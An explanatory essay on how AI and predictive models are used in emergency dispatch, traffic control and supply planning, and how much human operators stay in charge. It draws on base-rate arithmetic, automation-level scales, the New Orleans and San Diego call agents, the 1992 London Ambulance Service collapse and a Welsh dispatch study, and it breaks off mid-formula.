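# Human control of AI in emergency dispatch, road traffic and supply chains: testing models before use and keeping operators in charge

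## Dispatch centres, traffic control rooms and supply agencies, and what their models predict

Emergency dispatch centres answer calls for help and send ambulances, fire engines or police patrols. Callers dial 911 in the United States and 112 in most of Europe. Traffic control rooms keep roads moving and deal with crashes, and emergency supply agencies buy, store and ship the food, water and medicine that people need after a disaster. Staff in all three public services work with predictive models, which are software that learns from past records to estimate unknowns, such as whether a caller's husband is in cardiac arrest or how many ambulances a district will need on Friday night. A person normally keeps the final decision, though how much that person really decides depends on the details of the job.

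### One call, from ring to arrival

Suppose a man collapses in his kitchen and his wife dials 911. Most centres handle a common call like this in roughly the same order, though the details differ.

The telephone network routes each emergency call to a centre according to the caller's location. The *call-taker*, who answers, questions the caller and records what is wrong, asks for the address first, since an ambulance can go to an address even if the line drops. The call-taker then asks what has happened. Many medical centres provide a script with a fixed order of questions (is he awake, is he breathing normally?), and the answers lead to a code for the type of emergency and its urgency. Doctors and managers decide in advance which answers count as urgent, but the call-taker still has to interpret what the caller says. If a caller says of her husband, "he's sort of snoring", the call-taker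 has a few seconds to work out whether he is asleep or making the gasping noises that often accompany cardiac arrest.

The code goes into *computer-aided dispatch*, the software that holds open incidents, the position and status of vehicles, and the log of decisions. A *dispatcher*, who decides which vehicle goes where and in what order, often sees the incident while the caller is still talking. In many centres the software already recommends the closest suitable ambulances. The dispatcher may accept the top recommendation, or reject it because the crew is minutes from the end of a twelve-hour shift, a bridge is shut, or the ambulance is the last one left on that side of the city. If four calls are waiting and two ambulances are free, the dispatcher also decides which callers wait.

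Meanwhile, the call-taker stays on the line and talks the wife through chest compressions. The crew accept the job, choose the route and press a button on arrival to update the log. Until they arrive, the dispatcher can still divert them to a more serious emergency. Once they are in the kitchen, they largely decide on treatment and which hospital to use.

In small centres one person may do both jobs, but in larger ones a call can change hands. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* recounts that the city used to run separate police and fire call centres, and staff passed fire and medical calls from one to the other until the two merged. Tony Bueno, who directs the merged department, says it has met the industry benchmark of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20 every month for a year and a half. The benchmark measures only how quickly calls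 are answered, so a centre could meet it every month and still code the collapsed man in the kitchen call as a fainting case.

### Traffic control rooms and supply agencies

In a *traffic control room*, operators watch roads through cameras and sensors and set signs, signals and lane closures. Traffic signals change automatically, either on fixed plans or on adaptive ones that respond to measured traffic, so most of what happens needs no decision from an operator. Unlike an ambulance, which stays put until a dispatcher sends it, a signal keeps changing until an operator steps in. Operators handle the exceptions. When a sensor alarm or a phone call suggests a crash, for example, an operator finds it on camera, closes the lane, lowers the speed limit upstream and calls the police or a recovery truck.

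Planners at an emergency supply agency estimate how many people a flood or an epidemic will affect and what those people will need, then decide what to buy, which warehouses to keep it in and when to release it. These decisions can take days or months, so planners have time to ask a colleague what is wrong with a forecast, which a dispatcher with a call waiting cannot do. Planners also find out later when a forecast was wrong. If an expected outbreak never comes, the vaccine expires in a warehouse a year or two after the agency ordered it.

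### The four tasks

Researchers divide the work differently, by the problem a model has to solve. *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (Mukhopadhyay, 2023), a tutorial that uses road accidents as its running example, splits emergency response into four tasks: predicting incidents, detecting them, positioning vehicles and dispatching them.

**Predicting** means estimating how many incidents will occur in a given place and period. The modeller fits a function f(X | w, θ), where X is the number of incidents (or the time between them), w is a set of features such as weather, traffic volume and hour of day, and θ is the set of parameters that best fit past records. A Poisson model is a common choice for counts, but it assumes that the variance equals the mean, which is usually false for emergency data. It also handles zeros poorly, and emergency data has many of them because most roads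 have no accident in any given hour. A zero-inflated Poisson model handles the zeros by mixing two processes, one that always yields zero and one that yields ordinary counts. Whichever model is used, minor crashes often go unreported, so its predictions will partly reflect where people report crashes. The problem is worse in policing, as Mukhopadhyay points out, because past enforcement can bias the data against particular communities and areas.

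**Detection** models try to find a crash before the first call about it. They search camera footage, social media posts or drivers' reports on apps such as Waze, first for a sign that something has happened and then for the place, time and damage. Mukhopadhyay gives the example of a model by Senarath that finds crashes in drivers' app reports. The more precisely the model specifies place and time, the less accurate it is. This trade-off is awkward for dispatchers, who need a location to send an ambulance.

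**Positioning** means choosing where vehicles wait. One classic model, the maximal covering location problem, places a fixed number of stations to cover as much of the area as possible.

The usual rule for **sending** vehicles is to pick the closest free one. This does not always give the shortest response times in the long run, because it can empty a busy district just before the next call from there. Modellers often treat dispatch as a Markov decision process. The *state* describes which vehicles are free and how much demand to expect, an *action* sends one of them, and the solution is a *policy*, a rule that picks the action with the best expected result in every state. A real city has far too many states to solve for all of them, so some systems compute a good action only for the current one. But first responders told Mukhopadhyay that law and ethics can oblige them to send the closest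 vehicle to a critical incident, even where that choice is provably worse over time.

The snoring question from the kitchen does not fit any of the four very well. It is closest to detection, except that someone has already called and the hard part is working out what the call is about.

### Why a good model can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose that a model processes the audio of emergency calls and alerts the call-taker when it estimates a cardiac arrest. In an invented batch of 10,000 calls, 100 really concern a cardiac arrest. That share, 1%, is the *base rate*. The model does as follows:

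| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Both figures sound excellent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, and it is 90 of 585, about 15%. More than five alerts in six are false. The reason is that 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one, and the general formula makes the dependence on the base rate plain:

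positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Now suppose that the centre runs the same model only on calls about unconscious people, 10% of whom are in cardiac arrest (again an invented figure). If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, positive predictive value rises to 67%, so the call-taker has much better reason to believe the model when it flags a cardiac arrest.

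Accuracy, the share of all calls that a model gets right, is nearly useless in this setting. The model in the table gets about 95% right, but a model that never gave an alert would get 99% right and miss every cardiac arrest. Mukhopadhyay says, more mildly, that practitioners may care more about false alerts and the balance between precision and recall (computer scientists' names for positive predictive value and sensitivity) than about standard accuracy.

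### Too many calls, too few people

American 911 centres have been buying AI mainly because they get more calls than their staff can handle. Very little of this modelling explains those purchases.

The national figures are mostly second-hand. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* reports more than 240 million 911 calls a year, citing the National Emergency Number Association, a professional body. (Mukhopadhyay gives the same number for medical calls alone, which looks like a mistake.) The Police1 article also cites the federal National 911 Program's finding that non-emergency calls exceed 60% of volume in some places. Dispatchers at one centre in the Salt Lake Valley handle about 1.1 million calls a year, including 600,000 non-emergency calls about things like noisy parties or where to go for fingerprinting, according to FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency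 calls in the Salt Lake Valley*.

These calls matter to the man in the kitchen because the people who answer his call may have to answer them too. When calls surge and staff are short, all calls go through one queue regardless of urgency, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of callers are left on hold each year, partly because of understaffing.

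It is harder to say how short of staff the centres are. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey Offers Insight on the 911 Profession* (2023) reports that 82% of centres said they were understaffed and struggling to hire. That figure comes from 841 responses to a survey by the association and Carbyne, a company that sells call-handling systems, not from a government count. Police1 cites an estimate from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch that between 15% and over 30% of dispatchers leave each year, which would mean centres are always training new staff.

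### What the centres have bought

In March 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed the main uses of AI in dispatch centres. Apart from gunshot and wildfire sensors, most of the tools transcribe calls, translate them, answer routine ones or review them afterwards. Nashville's centre has used live transcription since June 2024. CISA says translation software lets staff in New Orleans process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside translator. But the centre's director told NTIA that staff still rely on translation services and use the software for the critical period before an interpreter joins the call. The two statements may describe different stages of the same project.

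Milwaukee's tool, CommsCoach, is not used during live calls. Trainers use it to build practice calls with background noise such as a gunshot or a crowd; before, they made noise by banging on a desk. It also analyses the recording of every real call to check whether the call-taker followed the training, including the order of the questions. Trainers previously picked calls to check at random. Urban Milwaukee reports that the city pays $64,000 a year under a three-year contract, which Bueno says is a third of the full price. The tool probably still changes live calls a little, because call-takers learn what earns good marks, and a fixed order of questions is easier to mark than a good guess about a snoring noise. Bueno has hinted that real-time tools will follow. The vendor, GovWorx, also sells a product called CommsCoach ASSIST, and APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency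 Communications* announces a 2026 partnership to build the professional body's call protocols into it.

Other dispatch tools rank calls or make recommendations. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords in live calls and alerts supervisors to the critical ones, so it influences which calls get a second listener. A chatbot on a non-emergency line has to work out which callers need to speak to a person and which only need a phone number. CISA describes all of these tools, including transcription, as decision support, which properly means a system that gives information or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. But some of their errors are easier to notice than others. A call-taker can check a transcript against the caller's voice, but a call that a ranking tool wrongly puts at the bottom is much harder to catch because everyone is paying attention to the calls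 ranked above it.

Some of the tools also complete tasks without a human operator. In April 2024 the system in Monterey County, California, received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. NTIA's fact sheet quotes the county's 911 director calling this a 30.31% improvement in operational efficiency, but 30.31% is the share of calls the system resolved, and the director's own estimate of the efficiency gain is 7 to 10%. Neither figure measures whether the 2,920 callers got what they needed.

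### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The latest national figure, from December, is that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). It comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The share of centres with a working tool is probably well below 42%, because "evaluating" could include a centre that has only seen one sales demonstration. The survey also counted individual respondents rather than centres, and unless the organisers selected them at random, people interested in AI were more likely to answer.

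Other surveys from 2026 don't settle the matter. Intrado (2026), a supplier of 911 technology, says that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, which is a higher figure for a stricter condition. Both figures could be right if staff use general chatbots in centres that have no AI project of their own, or the two surveys may have reached different people. Verizon (2026) reports daily use by nearly 32% of public safety personnel, almost three times the share a year before, but that figure covers all public safety services. Much of the use is office work. The top three applications in PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety*, which also surveyed public safety workers generally, are report writing, data analysis and internal communication such as emails and memos. Adoption is also uneven. FOX 13 reports that 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres already use AI on their non-emergency lines.

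So we can infer very little from a figure like 42% about how many dispatchers get advice from a model on which ambulance to send. The professionals in Carey's report wanted AI to begin with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls instead, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Intrado goes further and says that a person must expressly approve every step an AI system takes in the real world, from sending a vehicle to closing an incident. That may well describe current practice in dispatching ambulances, but it doesn't seem to describe the whole field, since software in Monterey County was already handling nearly a hundred callers a day on its own in the spring of 2024.

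## The difference between assisting an operator and replacing one

Centre managers tend to call any software they buy an assistant, even software like Monterey County's that finishes calls alone, so the label isn't very informative. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more careful description by splitting a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the kitchen call, software could gather information by transcribing the wife's words, analyse it by estimating that the snoring means cardiac arrest, choose by picking an ambulance, and act by sending the address to the crew's screen. A centre can automate each function to a different degree, so one tool may do nearly all of the gathering and none of the choosing.

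They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a call-taker with a live transcript may start reading it when she should be listening to the caller.

### What happens if the person does nothing?

For choosing and acting, the three researchers used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed in the 1970s. The right-hand column below is an addition to the scale.

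| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a fixed time unless the person vetoes it | The computer's choice goes ahead |
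| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), only on request (8), or only when its own rules call for it (9) | The computer's choice goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person | The computer's choice goes ahead |

The dividing line falls between levels 5 and 6 and depends on what happens if the human does nothing. If nothing happens until a person acts or approves, there is a *human in the loop*, and the tool assists. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, there is a *human on the loop*, as with speed limits that change automatically on a motorway. From level 8 upwards, the person may not find out in time to stop the action, so the system has replaced the operator for that decision. A level 7 system may or may not replace the operator, depending on whether its action can be reversed. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance that software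 sent two minutes ago, but will find it harder to reach a caller who has hung up.

The test has to be applied to each function separately. Software that reorders the queue of waiting calls changes who gets help first even if no operator acts, although it never sends a vehicle. Requiring an operator to act before anything happens is not always safe either, because a patient may go without help while a correct recommendation waits for a dispatcher who is on another line.

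Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with their fellow researcher Kaber that such scales may not describe what operators in real control rooms actually do. It therefore seems better to use the test to find where a person's silence counts as consent, and to use other evidence to predict how the person will behave.

### New Orleans: repeat calls about a crash

Passing drivers often report crashes in New Orleans, and the city's 911 centre gets 20 or more calls about each one, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Someone reporting a heart attack can end up waiting behind a dozen drivers reporting the same crash.

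Since autumn 2023, an AI agent from Carbyne has answered some 911 calls in New Orleans. According to Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), it does so only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre has already logged. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Anything other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The agent tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more to report, but may otherwise hang up. The district told Fox News that the agent cannot end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and that it is not a large language model like ChatGPT.

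The district published its explanation after the Shreveport Times reported that AI would replace humans in answering the city's 911 calls. The newspaper later corrected the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

On this system, the test gives different results for callers and operators. If the *caller* does nothing, a person takes the call, which is a sensible default. If the *operators* do nothing (under the district's rule, they are all busy at this point), the agent answers anyway, and a driver who says yes and hangs up never speaks to a person. No operator takes part in that call or supervises it. Only the driver can stop the process, and he has to judge whether he has "more to report" without knowing what the centre has already heard. Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that callers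 get no explicit warning that they are talking to AI, though the voice is obviously not human. The district has not replaced its staff, but the software does replace an operator on each call that the agent handles alone.

New Orleans's AI agent handles between 15 and 18 of every 20 calls about a crash, according to the district's figures in IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. That share is surprisingly high if, as the district says, the agent answers only when every operator is busy. It could be right, since a burst of crash calls is what fills the lines. But Government Technology describes a looser rule, under which anyone who calls from within 200 metres of a live crash goes straight to the agent. The agent would then sometimes replace a free operator, rather than only sparing callers a wait on hold.

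The evidence that the agent works is thin. A district spokesman told IBTimes UK that staff had audited every call in the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly", without defining "properly". Fox News has a little more: staff reviewed all the calls from the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. A false positive here is presumably a caller with some other emergency whom the agent took for a repeat. An auditor can hear on the recording that a man said yes and hung up, but not what he would have said if a call-taker had asked him what he could see. (How much safety any number of error-free calls can prove is a statistical question, which belongs with testing.)

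### San Diego County: the non-emergency line

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office gives its agent a much broader job, on a line where less is usually at stake. The agent, Hyper, has answered non-emergency calls since March 2026. Police1 reports that it takes up to 20% of the line's 1,200 to 1,800 daily calls. It asks what the caller wants, then gives an answer, texts a link or transfers the call. If it cannot work out how to help, it sends the caller to the queue for the 911 operators, who also staff the non-emergency line.

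Staff gave Hyper more autonomy in steps. After months of testing on recordings, they let it answer live calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours, with a human on the loop, meaning that people watched and could intervene. It now runs day and night. Staff still monitor and adjust it, but a call about a noisy party ends when the caller has an answer, without any action from them. Hyper has replaced the operator on that call, as the New Orleans agent does on a repeat report.

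Dispatching deputies is meant to remain a human decision. But some dispatchers worried that they needed the system's permission to send a deputy, and Captain Nathan Rowley, who commands the centre, admits that he could have explained the system better to his staff. If the dispatchers had acted on that worry, they would have waited for the software to approve their decisions, which nobody had designed or bought it to do.

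### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service tried to automate much more than call answering, using far simpler software than today's. The official account is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

Under the old system, a control assistant wrote each 999 call on a paper form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end identified duplicates and passed each form to an allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using radio reports and notes on each vehicle, and a dispatcher phoned the station or had the crew called by radio. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes. It was slow, and spotting duplicates relied on memory, which the inquiry team thought error-prone.

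Managers wanted the replacement to be as automatic as possible. A tracking system would report where each ambulance was, crews would press buttons to report their status, and software would propose the nearest free vehicle. If that vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. Human allocators would see only the remaining cases.

The "does nothing" test puts this system at level 5, which counts as assistance, because a person had to accept each proposal. But the call-taker's job had been to write down calls, and the allocators, who knew the vehicles and districts, no longer saw most of them. The design also left little room for disagreement. The inquiry team observed that regular attempts to second-guess the system "would impair its performance". When a crew took a different vehicle from the one allocated, as crews often did, the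 system generated an exception message that someone in the control room had to clear by hand. The test should therefore also cover what happens if the person does something *else*. An approval step gives no protection if the person who approves has no grounds for refusing, or if refusing makes the whole system work worse.

The service also lost a lot of local knowledge. Stations no longer had a say in which of their vehicles to send. The software chose the nearest vehicle wherever it came from, so crews ended up further and further from base, in streets they didn't know. They also lost voice contact with the control room, which had given people a chance to notice when a vehicle was not where the records placed it. A new control room layout separated staff from the colleagues they used to solve problems with. Managers had considered some of the old habits outdated and hoped the computer would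 end them, which the inquiry team called misguided or naive.

The design depended on nearly perfect information about vehicles, which it never had. Radio channels overloaded at shift changes, so status reports arrived late. Some crews pressed the wrong buttons or none, for reasons ranging from poor training to alleged sabotage. An error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody fixed it until October 1992.

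On 26 October the service went live across all of London at once, without paper backup, and errors began to cause further errors. Wrong positions led to wrong allocations, which made journeys longer. People still waiting rang again, and staff, who also had to deal with the exception messages, failed to recognise many of these calls as duplicates. The Independent reported that some calls vanished, some incidents got more than one ambulance, and other callers waited several hours.

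A simple model shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose that every call, including a repeat call, leads on average to *k* further calls because help is late. Then *N* original calls become

*N* + *kN* + *k*²*N* + … = *N* ÷ (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

If *k* is 0.2, then 1,500 emergencies produce 1,875 calls. At 0.5 they produce 3,000, and as *k* approaches 1 the total grows without limit. The values of *k* are invented, but 1,500 is within the range of daily 999 calls that London received. Extra calls also cause further delay, which raises *k*.

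That is roughly what happened. The Health Secretary told Parliament two days later that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). But the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found that neither 26 nor 27 October had been exceptionally busy, and that calls rose largely because of unrecognised duplicates and people ringing back. The computer mostly did what its designers intended on those days. It didn't fail technically until 4 November, when a minor programming error crashed the system and the untested switch to the backup didn't work.

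It is hard to say how much of the collapse was caused by automating a human decision, because the software was unfinished, the training was patchy, and the main contractor had never built anything similar. A system in that state might have failed at almost any level of automation. But the service had kept going for months using parts of the system, with many of the same tracking and radio faults, while allocators still chose the vehicles. The collapse came when they stopped choosing most of them. Too much else changed that day for a clean comparison, but this suggests that the allocators had been compensating for errors that nobody had counted.

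The inquiry team found unanimous support for computerised dispatch and recommended that London keep planning to replace its paper system, this time in steps, with the most useful ones first where possible. It said staff should have full confidence in the new system, the backup should be fully tested, and the timetable should allow for consultation, testing and training. It also asked news outlets that had reported deaths to make clear that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. San Diego County took much the same approach with its five-minute trials, and a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts plans to phase in its own AI agent for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

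### The case for giving routine calls to a machine

Few people now propose what London attempted. The current argument is that a machine can be allowed to take routine calls because staff are short, many calls are duplicates or minor, and mistakes on such calls do little harm.

Many emergency call centres are short of staff. That is a reason to hire more people or take some work off the existing staff, but it doesn't show which calls are safe to hand to an AI agent. The director of the New Orleans district, Karl Fasold, estimates that it is about 40% short of full staffing, and the centre in Lake County, Indiana, has a "critical" shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Centres also buy these agents without a shortage. Norfolk, Virginia, had 16 of its 83 posts vacant in August 2026, but its 911 manager, Steven Summerlin, told WVTF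 (*Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?*, 2026) that a typical shift has enough people for both the 911 and non-emergency lines. Norfolk launched its agent in September because non-emergency callers were waiting behind 911 calls. The Salt Lake Valley centre is installing one after adding more posts in two years than ever before, its director told FOX 13.

The claim that many calls are duplicates or minor also holds up. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that about 70% of the Salt Lake Valley centre's 600,000 non-emergency calls a year are routine questions. That is 420,000 calls, about half of the centre's total of 850,000 by KSL's count, or 38% of FOX 13's higher total. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports that the agent already handles more than 40% of non-emergency calls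 in Norfolk.

But someone normally has to listen to a call to know that it is routine. Norfolk sends calls that need police or firefighters to a live operator, so the agent has to identify those calls before any operator has heard them. The centre has therefore automated some of the analysis as well as the answering, and calls like the one about the snoring husband are difficult to analyse.

The argument mostly depends on the premise that mistakes on these calls do little harm. Fasold, who plans to put an AI agent on the city's 311 information line, says of errors there that "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". He told Axios that an error on a 911 call could lead to someone's death.

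He is right about most errors. If an agent gives the wrong opening hours for the fingerprinting office, somebody wastes a trip. But Norfolk's agent also answers routine questions that matter more, such as whether callers need to evacuate before a storm and where the shelters are. Software can also repeat a mistake very quickly. Lake County's agent has handled as many as 300 calls at once in training, so it could give hundreds of families a wrong shelter address in the time a tired call-taker would take to give it to one.

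Mistaking an emergency for a routine call is the more serious kind of error, because the harm can be as severe as the emergency itself. HSJ's *NHS 111 calls closed in error could have harmed patients* reports that almost 30 calls to Britain's non-emergency health line never reached the ambulance service, although triage had found that the patients needed an ambulance. Two patients may have suffered harm. The report does not attribute the errors to AI, but the calls had come in on a line meant for problems that can wait.

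Duplicate calls can mislead in the same way. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Robert Fray*, a coroner's report, describes four 999 calls about one patient. In the third, a clinician at a dialysis centre said that the centre was closing and Mr Fray was going home. A neighbour made the fourth from Mr Fray's home address and reported worse symptoms. The call assessor didn't connect it with the earlier calls because the address was different, and the ambulance went to the dialysis centre, which had shut. The assessor was human, so the case isn't evidence that people handle repeat calls well, but it shows that a repeat call can carry vital new information. A driver in New Orleans could truthfully answer "yes" when asked about a crash that the centre has already logged, then hang up without mentioning that one of the cars is now on fire.

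The Bourbon Street attack tests the premise on the kind of call New Orleans bought its agent to answer. Early on 1 January 2025 a driver rammed a crowd there, in an attack that killed 14 people and injured 35, according to Axios' *New Orleans leaders face questions over preventability of terror attack* (2025). The AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and for roughly 20 seconds the centre had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run, Fasold said in the Government Technology article. The agent is supposed to answer only when a crash is already on the log, so it is odd that it took these calls. Perhaps an officer had reported a crash by radio, or an earlier one nearby was still open.

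The 20 seconds may have made no difference, and a person might have done no better. NOPD News' *NOPD Responds to Fatal Traffic Crash in Eighth District Involving Multiple Victims* (2025), a police statement from the same day, still lists the attack under "Traffic Fatality/Hit and Run". But the attack looked like a crash at first, and crashes are the only calls the district trusts the agent to answer first. The district's three-month audit offers no reassurance about the attack either, because it ended long before.

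The fair comparison is between the harm from urgent calls that an agent wrongly keeps and the harm it prevents by freeing operators sooner. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, told IBTimes UK that missing even one case puts a life at risk, but that is too strict a standard for banning the agents, because people die on hold as well. There is some evidence on the harm prevented, mostly from interested parties. Carbyne says distressed callers in New Orleans got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average, and Rowley says waits on San Diego County's non-emergency line have halved. Summerlin hopes for faster emergency response in Norfolk but gave WTKR no supporting data. None of these reports includes a count of the urgent calls that an agent kept when it should have passed them on.

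A centre can reduce that number by making the agent quicker to hand over, but staff then have to take more calls. The Salt Lake Valley centre has set its agent to be "very sensitive" to emergencies, its director told KSL. In an invented example, 20 of every 10,000 calls to a non-emergency line are urgent. An agent that passes on 90% of the urgent calls and 10% of the others misses two emergencies and sends staff about 1,000 calls. If the centre makes the agent more cautious, so that it passes on 99% of the urgent calls and 40% of the others, it misses one emergency in every 50,000 calls, but staff get about 4,000 of every 10,000 calls. The cautious agent may well be the better purchase, but it saves staff a third fewer calls, which matters to a centre that bought it to cover vacancies.

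## Choosing which decision to assist

The agents in Norfolk and New Orleans take over whole calls. A centre can instead leave every call with its staff and choose a single decision for a model to assist. Sending help to the man in the kitchen takes perhaps a dozen decisions, and a model that helps with one can get in the way at the next. After looking closely at dispatch, researchers in Wales and in Nashville, Tennessee, both used their models for something other than choosing the ambulance, even though that is the dispatcher's main job and so the obvious decision to assist.

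### Wales: 15 incidents out of 2,000 calls

The Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre in Cwmbran receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A critical care clinician and an allocator work twelve-hour shifts there, watching the list of calls for patients who need the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit before they reach hospital. They send a specialist team, by helicopter or fast car, to about 15 incidents a day. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call regardless, so the pair only decide which patients also get a specialist team.

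In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) asked whether software could help this critical care hub, and they studied the work before building anything. They had reason to be careful, because an accurate model had failed to improve dispatchers' decisions in an earlier trial in Copenhagen. They used *ethnography*, the close observation of people in their own setting. A researcher spent more than 50 hours in the hub, including five shift handovers, and about another 50 in meetings and discussions. The researcher then did 22 hours of structured observation over three day shifts and two night shifts, using the first five hours to develop a coding scheme and the other 17 to record who spoke to whom, and why. Ethical rules prevented the researcher from viewing the screens, so the study has better evidence of what the staff said than of what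 they were reading at the time.

The staff had an exchange with each other or with an outsider every two minutes on average. The most common kind was an update on the general situation, such as when a team would be free. In the busiest hour of one shift, the pair volunteered 20 of these updates and asked for only two. They share much of what they know about their teams in half-sentences and never enter it into a computer.

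The pair make three main decisions about a call:

| Decision | What the staff have to go on | Calls that reach this point |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to *view* it | One line in the list: a code, a place, an approximate age, a few words from the call-taker | All of them |
| Whether to *interrogate* it | The call-taker's full notes, which open with a mouse click | Over half |
| Whether to *dispatch* a team | What they hear from the caller, a bystander or an ambulance crew, and sometimes video | Under 2% |

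To find out more about a call, dispatchers listen in, type questions for the call-taker to ask, or phone someone at the scene. In rare cases they send a team at once without doing any of this.

### Why the first decision suits a model

Choosing which calls to open is hard to do well by eye, though it sounds like the least important of the three decisions. The list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and can reach 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Lines move as call-takers update them. When both staff are on the phone, nobody watches the list, sometimes for more than half an hour, and both have to catch up afterwards. A call's line can also be misleading. If a heavy object knocks someone over and lands on him, the call-taker may code the incident as a fall and, following the script, ask how far he fell instead of what is lying on top of him.

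Wilson and colleagues found practical reasons to start here. The information is limited, but it's all text in a single system, and the supplier already offers a way to show extra content in a web version of the list. The researchers plan to add a simple score to each line. Clinicians could quickly check a few scores each shift, which would give the developers a steady supply of corrections.

False alarms also do little harm at this step. Suppose a score catches 90% of the 15 calls a day that should get a team and wrongly marks 10% of the other 1,985 (both percentages are invented). It marks about 212 calls, of which only 13 or 14 should get a team, so its positive predictive value is about 6%. The list could still be quite useful for choosing which calls to open first, because staff already open more than 1,000 a day, but it would be absurd to use it to suggest dispatches, since the service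 has teams at just four bases.

The hub once let call-takers flag calls that might interest the critical care staff, but they flagged many that didn't need a team and missed many that did, and the service removed the function. The call-takers had heard the callers, whereas the score would be based only on the line in the list. However, most call-takers have no clinical training and were flagging calls on top of their main job, while the model could learn from the hub's own clinicians. The precedent makes a weak score a real possibility, though I would not call it decisive.

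At any step, missing a call means that a patient who needed a team goes without one. Two busy people already pass over some calls without opening them. If the list shows a score, they may start passing over calls because the score is low, and nobody else is looking for critical care patients among those calls. Any trial of the score should therefore count the low-scored calls that turned out to need a team, as well as the high-scored ones that didn't.

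### Why the staff doubted help with the later decisions

The hub's clinicians didn't want software to suggest dispatches. They felt they could check a suggestion properly only after reviewing the interrogated call themselves, and by then they would have done most of the work it was meant to save.

The staff also doubted that software could ask the necessary questions. If a baby is crying in the background of a call about a choking child, an unsure clinician immediately asks whether that baby is the patient, since a baby who can cry is getting some air. After a road accident, the clinician may ask how far the cyclist landed from the van, or whether the van has a dent. A colleague can explain a judgement in a few words, but the staff expected an algorithm's explanations to be long and hard to question. They particularly disliked the idea of software scrolling their screen to show its evidence.

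A good dispatch decision also depends on things the pair remember or have written down, such as what a particular crew can actually do, which hospital is short of space today, and which team had trouble with its equipment at the start of the shift. Staff would have to type all this into the system every time it changed, just when they are busiest.

It is also hard to know which past decisions were right. Records show whether a team gave critical care, but they look the same for patients who never needed the team, patients who died before it could do anything, and patients it only watched over on the way to hospital. That last case may have been a good use of the team. Patients who needed a team and never got one barely appear in the records. The right answer also depends on the day, because a borderline call is worth opening only when the list is short. Wilson and colleagues conclude that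 the clinicians' own judgement is the nearest thing to a correct answer that a model can learn from. That seems right, though a model trained this way will probably also learn to overlook what the clinicians tend to overlook.

The study is good evidence of how the hub works but much weaker evidence of what software can do there, because the staff were predicting how they would react to tools they had not used. Three of the five researchers also belong to the service. It is left to later experiments to test whether the score helps anyone.

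### Nashville: predicting the next crash

The Nashville researchers, most of them at Vanderbilt University, began with models and tried them on several decisions in turn.

Their predictions rest on *survival models*, which estimate how long it will be until something happens. Medical statisticians use them for the time until a patient dies. Here it is the time until the next crash, which Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*, model as

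log τ = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₘwₘ + y

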